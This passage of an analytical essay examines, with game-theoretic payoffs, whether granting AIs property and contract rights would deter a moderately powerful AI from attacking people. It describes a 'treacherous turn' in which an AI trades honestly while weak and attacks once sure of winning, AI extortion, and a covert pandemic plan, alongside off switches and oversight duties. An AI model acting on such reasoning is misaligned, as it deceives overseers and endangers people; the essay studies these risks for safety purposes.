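| 0.999 | 2,000 | 1 | 10 |

Ten deals is a small number for a system that could serve thousands of customers at once, and Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to make billions of agreements possible. But the result is easy to reverse. If the AI could do nearly everything people offered to do for it, and gained only 0.1 from each deal, it would need more than 200 deals a period. If instead it faced a 10 percent chance each period that its owner would shut it down however it behaved, its discount factor would fall from 0.99 to about 0.89, and it would need about 109 deals. A developer that regularly retires its models therefore weakens this restraint.

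Uncertainty about winning makes peace easier to keep. If an attack is worth 5,000 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, an AI with an 80 percent chance of success expects 4,000 from attacking, and more than five deals a period will deter it. If its chance is below 60 percent, peace is better for it even without trade. Doubt about the outcome may restrain an AI of moderate power as much as trade does.

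### What happens to the profits

An appendix to the article describes a shorter game of three rounds. Each side earns 4 in a round if both honour their contract. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent ends the game with 10, and if both attack, each ends with 2. Each side earns 12 if both honour the contract for all three rounds, so honouring it seems better than attacking.

The model in the Appendix has a fixed number of rounds, and it produces peace only because the attacker's total is 10 no matter when it attacks. An AI that trades honestly for two rounds has already earned 8, and it in effect loses that 8 if it attacks in the third. If it kept the 8, attacking in the third round would bring its total to 18, compared with 12 if it traded again. Both sides would then attack in the third round and, by backward induction, in the first. Salib and Goldstein themselves say in a footnote that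 peace emerges only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance.

A war might destroy much of what the AI had earned, which would partly justify the rule. But the AI would probably keep some of its gains, and if it won, it would also take what people had earned. In a game with no fixed end, past profits do not affect the choice, and the AI only compares future trade with what it would gain by attacking. That gain grows as trade makes people richer. Gatta and colleagues' trading agent had the same problem, because a good reputation brought it more money to steal.

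Peace also requires each side to trust the other. Even when continued trade is worth more than a surprise attack, a side that expects an attack does best to attack. If peace with trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should keep the peace only if it thinks people are at least 50 percent likely to do so. If it is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights before any AI is dangerous. People could keep everything a weak AI produced, so sharing it would be a credible sign that they meant to go on trading.

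*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, drops the assumption that people and AI start out independent, since a very capable AI would probably emerge in an economy that already used AI everywhere. If the AI runs supply chains and electricity grids but people still control the power plants, the draft assigns each side a payoff of 3,500 for peace and the AI 4,000 for a surprise attack. The AI therefore attacks, and people, who would have preferred peace, expect this and attack too. If the AI also depends on people to maintain and expand its data centres, peace is worth 4,000 to each side and a surprise attack only 3,000 to the AI, so peace can last. These payoffs are assumptions, but they show that peace depends on the AI losing more by doing without people than it gains by taking what they own. Robots that could maintain data centres would reduce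 the AI's dependence on people and make an attack more attractive.

### Good conduct while weak

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. They think an AI that people can reliably control is not much of a threat, and that rights would make no difference to one that could certainly overpower everybody. But a moderately powerful AI may grow into one that could overpower everybody. It could trade honestly while too weak to win, use its earnings to become stronger, and attack once it no longer needed anybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

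The treacherous turn resembles the last-round problem, because in both cases good conduct stops when future trade is no longer worth protecting. But a retiring juice seller does not choose to grow old, and his customers may know that he is about to retire, whereas the AI chooses when to end the relationship and only it knows when that will be. The AI also has a reason to wait. Suppose an attack now has a 50 percent chance of success, which makes it worth 2,500, and an attack in twenty periods would have a 95 percent chance. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later attack is worth about 3,900 today, and the AI can trade profitably in the meantime. Until it attacks, its record would look like that of a harmless AI, just as the calculating merchant's record looked like an honest merchant's.

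People who expected the turn would have a reason to attack first, while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian's explanation of why Sparta went to war with a rising Athens. They think trade avoids the trap because it benefits both sides, whereas a right not to be shut down only moves gains from one side to the other. But people who thought the turn was likely might still prefer to fight early, because the gains from trade would have to be very large to compensate them for losing everything later.

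The two authors accept that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful AI used them to become unbeatable. They reply that war is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. That certainty comes from their choice to model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose war without rights is certain and people would lose half the time, so their chance of disaster is 50 percent. If rights cut the chance of war to 20 percent but leave people only a 5 percent chance of winning it, the chance of disaster falls to 19 percent. But if the chance of war without rights was only 30 percent, the chance of disaster was 15 percent, and the same rights raise it to 19 percent.

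Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or spend its money on weapons or political influence. It might have to record how it used its computers and disclose the records to regulators. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, because a breach may do no immediate harm. These rules work only if somebody notices when the AI breaks them.

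People could also make victory less certain or less valuable. In the illustration above, even without trade, an attack that would otherwise be sure to succeed would not be worthwhile for the AI if an emergency off switch would defeat it more than 40 percent of the time. Another idea is a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might harm the AI far more than it harmed people.

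### What people could sell to a stronger AI

An AI that is better than people at every kind of work may still have a reason to hire them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because she can bill $500 in the half hour she saves.

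An AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers. It can copy itself, so it isn't short of time, but its copies need chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, hiring people makes sense because they don't need AI chips to live, and the AI can search for primes with the computing it would otherwise use to steer repair robots. If electricity is scarce, the argument fails, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

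They add that a more capable AI gains more from hiring people, because its own time or computing power is worth more. If Alice's rate rose to $10,000 an hour, hiring Betty would save her $4,700 instead of $200. This is true when the alternative is doing the work alone, but an AI able to take what it wants could also take what Betty owns. Suppose a technician's work saves an AI computing worth $50 an hour, and it pays her $20. Both benefit, and the AI gains $30 an hour. But if the land and electricity that keep her alive would be worth $40 an hour to the AI, it gains more by taking them. A more capable AI can make better use of her land as well as its own chips, so as it improves, either hiring her or taking her resources could become more profitable.

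Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. If a robot could do the technician's work using $1 worth of computing, the AI would pay her no more than $1.

Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. But human groups usually suffer heavy losses when they fight, so this is weak evidence about an AI that could win with few losses.

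Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition to show why AIs would need legal protection, but it is also a reason to doubt that the gains from trade will restrain someone who does not receive them. The Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, confiscated everything they owned, and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, and the country lost a great deal of trade, but the inquisitors kept the money. Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player, which works if they are copies with a common goal. If they are not, one AI could profit from an attack that ruined trade for the others.

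### An audience of other AIs

Other AIs might punish an AI that robbed people, because they would fear being robbed too. If it depended on trade with them, its reputation could restrain it even after it no longer needed people. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment reacted to one another's reputations, so this is at least possible.

But an audience is likely to protect a victim only if it sees the victim's case as relevant to its own. The electroplating company's customers had no reason to leave over the harm to the fishermen. AIs might similarly see an attack on people as no threat to themselves, especially if they expected a share of the proceeds. The lysine producers mostly kept their word to each other while they cheated their customers. An audience of AIs is therefore more likely to protect people if some of its members still need people or are weak enough to worry about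 being attacked next.

### Promises to a misaligned AI

Lukas Finnveden has written about making deals with misaligned AIs and keeping promises to them, as have Julian Stastny and co-authors. For example, a developer might promise an AI future resources for admitting that its goals differ from the developer's, or for doing honest work on making later systems safe.

Such a deal requires the smallest promise while the AI is weak. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning 5,000 by attacking, the attack is worth 500 to it, so it should accept any promise worth more than 500 if it trusts the developer completely. If it thinks the developer is only 50 percent likely to keep its promise, the promise has to be worth more than 1,000. An AI with a 90 percent chance of winning would want at least 4,500 even with complete trust, which leaves little for anyone else.

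Here the developer is the party that needs a reputation, and building one will be hard. Developers test their models with invented situations, such as the vending-machine business, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. The AI also cannot easily check a developer's record, because the developer largely controls what the AI learns. A developer could make its offers more believable by never making false ones in tests and by paying through an independent trustee. The developer would also have to decide who collects if it retires the model before the payment is due.

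### Objections to letting AIs own property

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar case for property and contract rights, and argues that they would also give AIs less reason to hide their goals. He imagines an AI of about human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole, it would risk being deactivated and unable to make more paperclips, so it would do better to earn money and buy them. He accepts that developers would still need some controls, and that the argument fails for an AI whose goal is to steal or do harm.

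Steven Byrnes objected in the comments on Barnett's post that rules only move the line an AI wants to cross. An AI that wants something the law forbids will look for a secret way to get it or try to get the law changed.

Barnett answered by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because they fail to reach or keep a bargain, not simply because they want different things. War destroys resources, so both sides would do better with some peaceful division of them. Salib and Goldstein use the same reasoning. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

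The same calculation is less reassuring when the sides are unequal. If the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, it can expect 72 percent of the resources from a war, and people can expect 8 percent. Peace is still better for both, but the AI will demand at least 72 percent. Byrnes replied to Barnett that such a bargain can amount to extortion, and that an AI that gets what it demands once can come back and ask for more. Trade might then prevent a war but leave people with little to trade.

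Byrnes added that an AI may do better by acting in secret, without bargaining. Being able to own property would help an AI make more paperclips, but also being able to start a pandemic unnoticed might help it make more still. In his example, an AI would double its wealth if the people it dealt with fell ill and died, and it would have a 40 percent chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its starting wealth on average. A fine cannot take more than the AI owns, so in this example people would have to catch it more than half the time to make the plan unprofitable on average.

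Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some rights that people have. They oppose a right to reproduce, because an AI can copy itself so easily that its copies could soon outnumber people. They also oppose a right to self-improvement, and broad privacy rights that would let an AI hide what it was building. They are less worried that people might grant property rights too early and be unable to take them back, because they expect people would quickly agree to withdraw an AI's rights if it tried to overthrow humanity and failed. But people could not do this if the AI waited to act until it was sure of winning.
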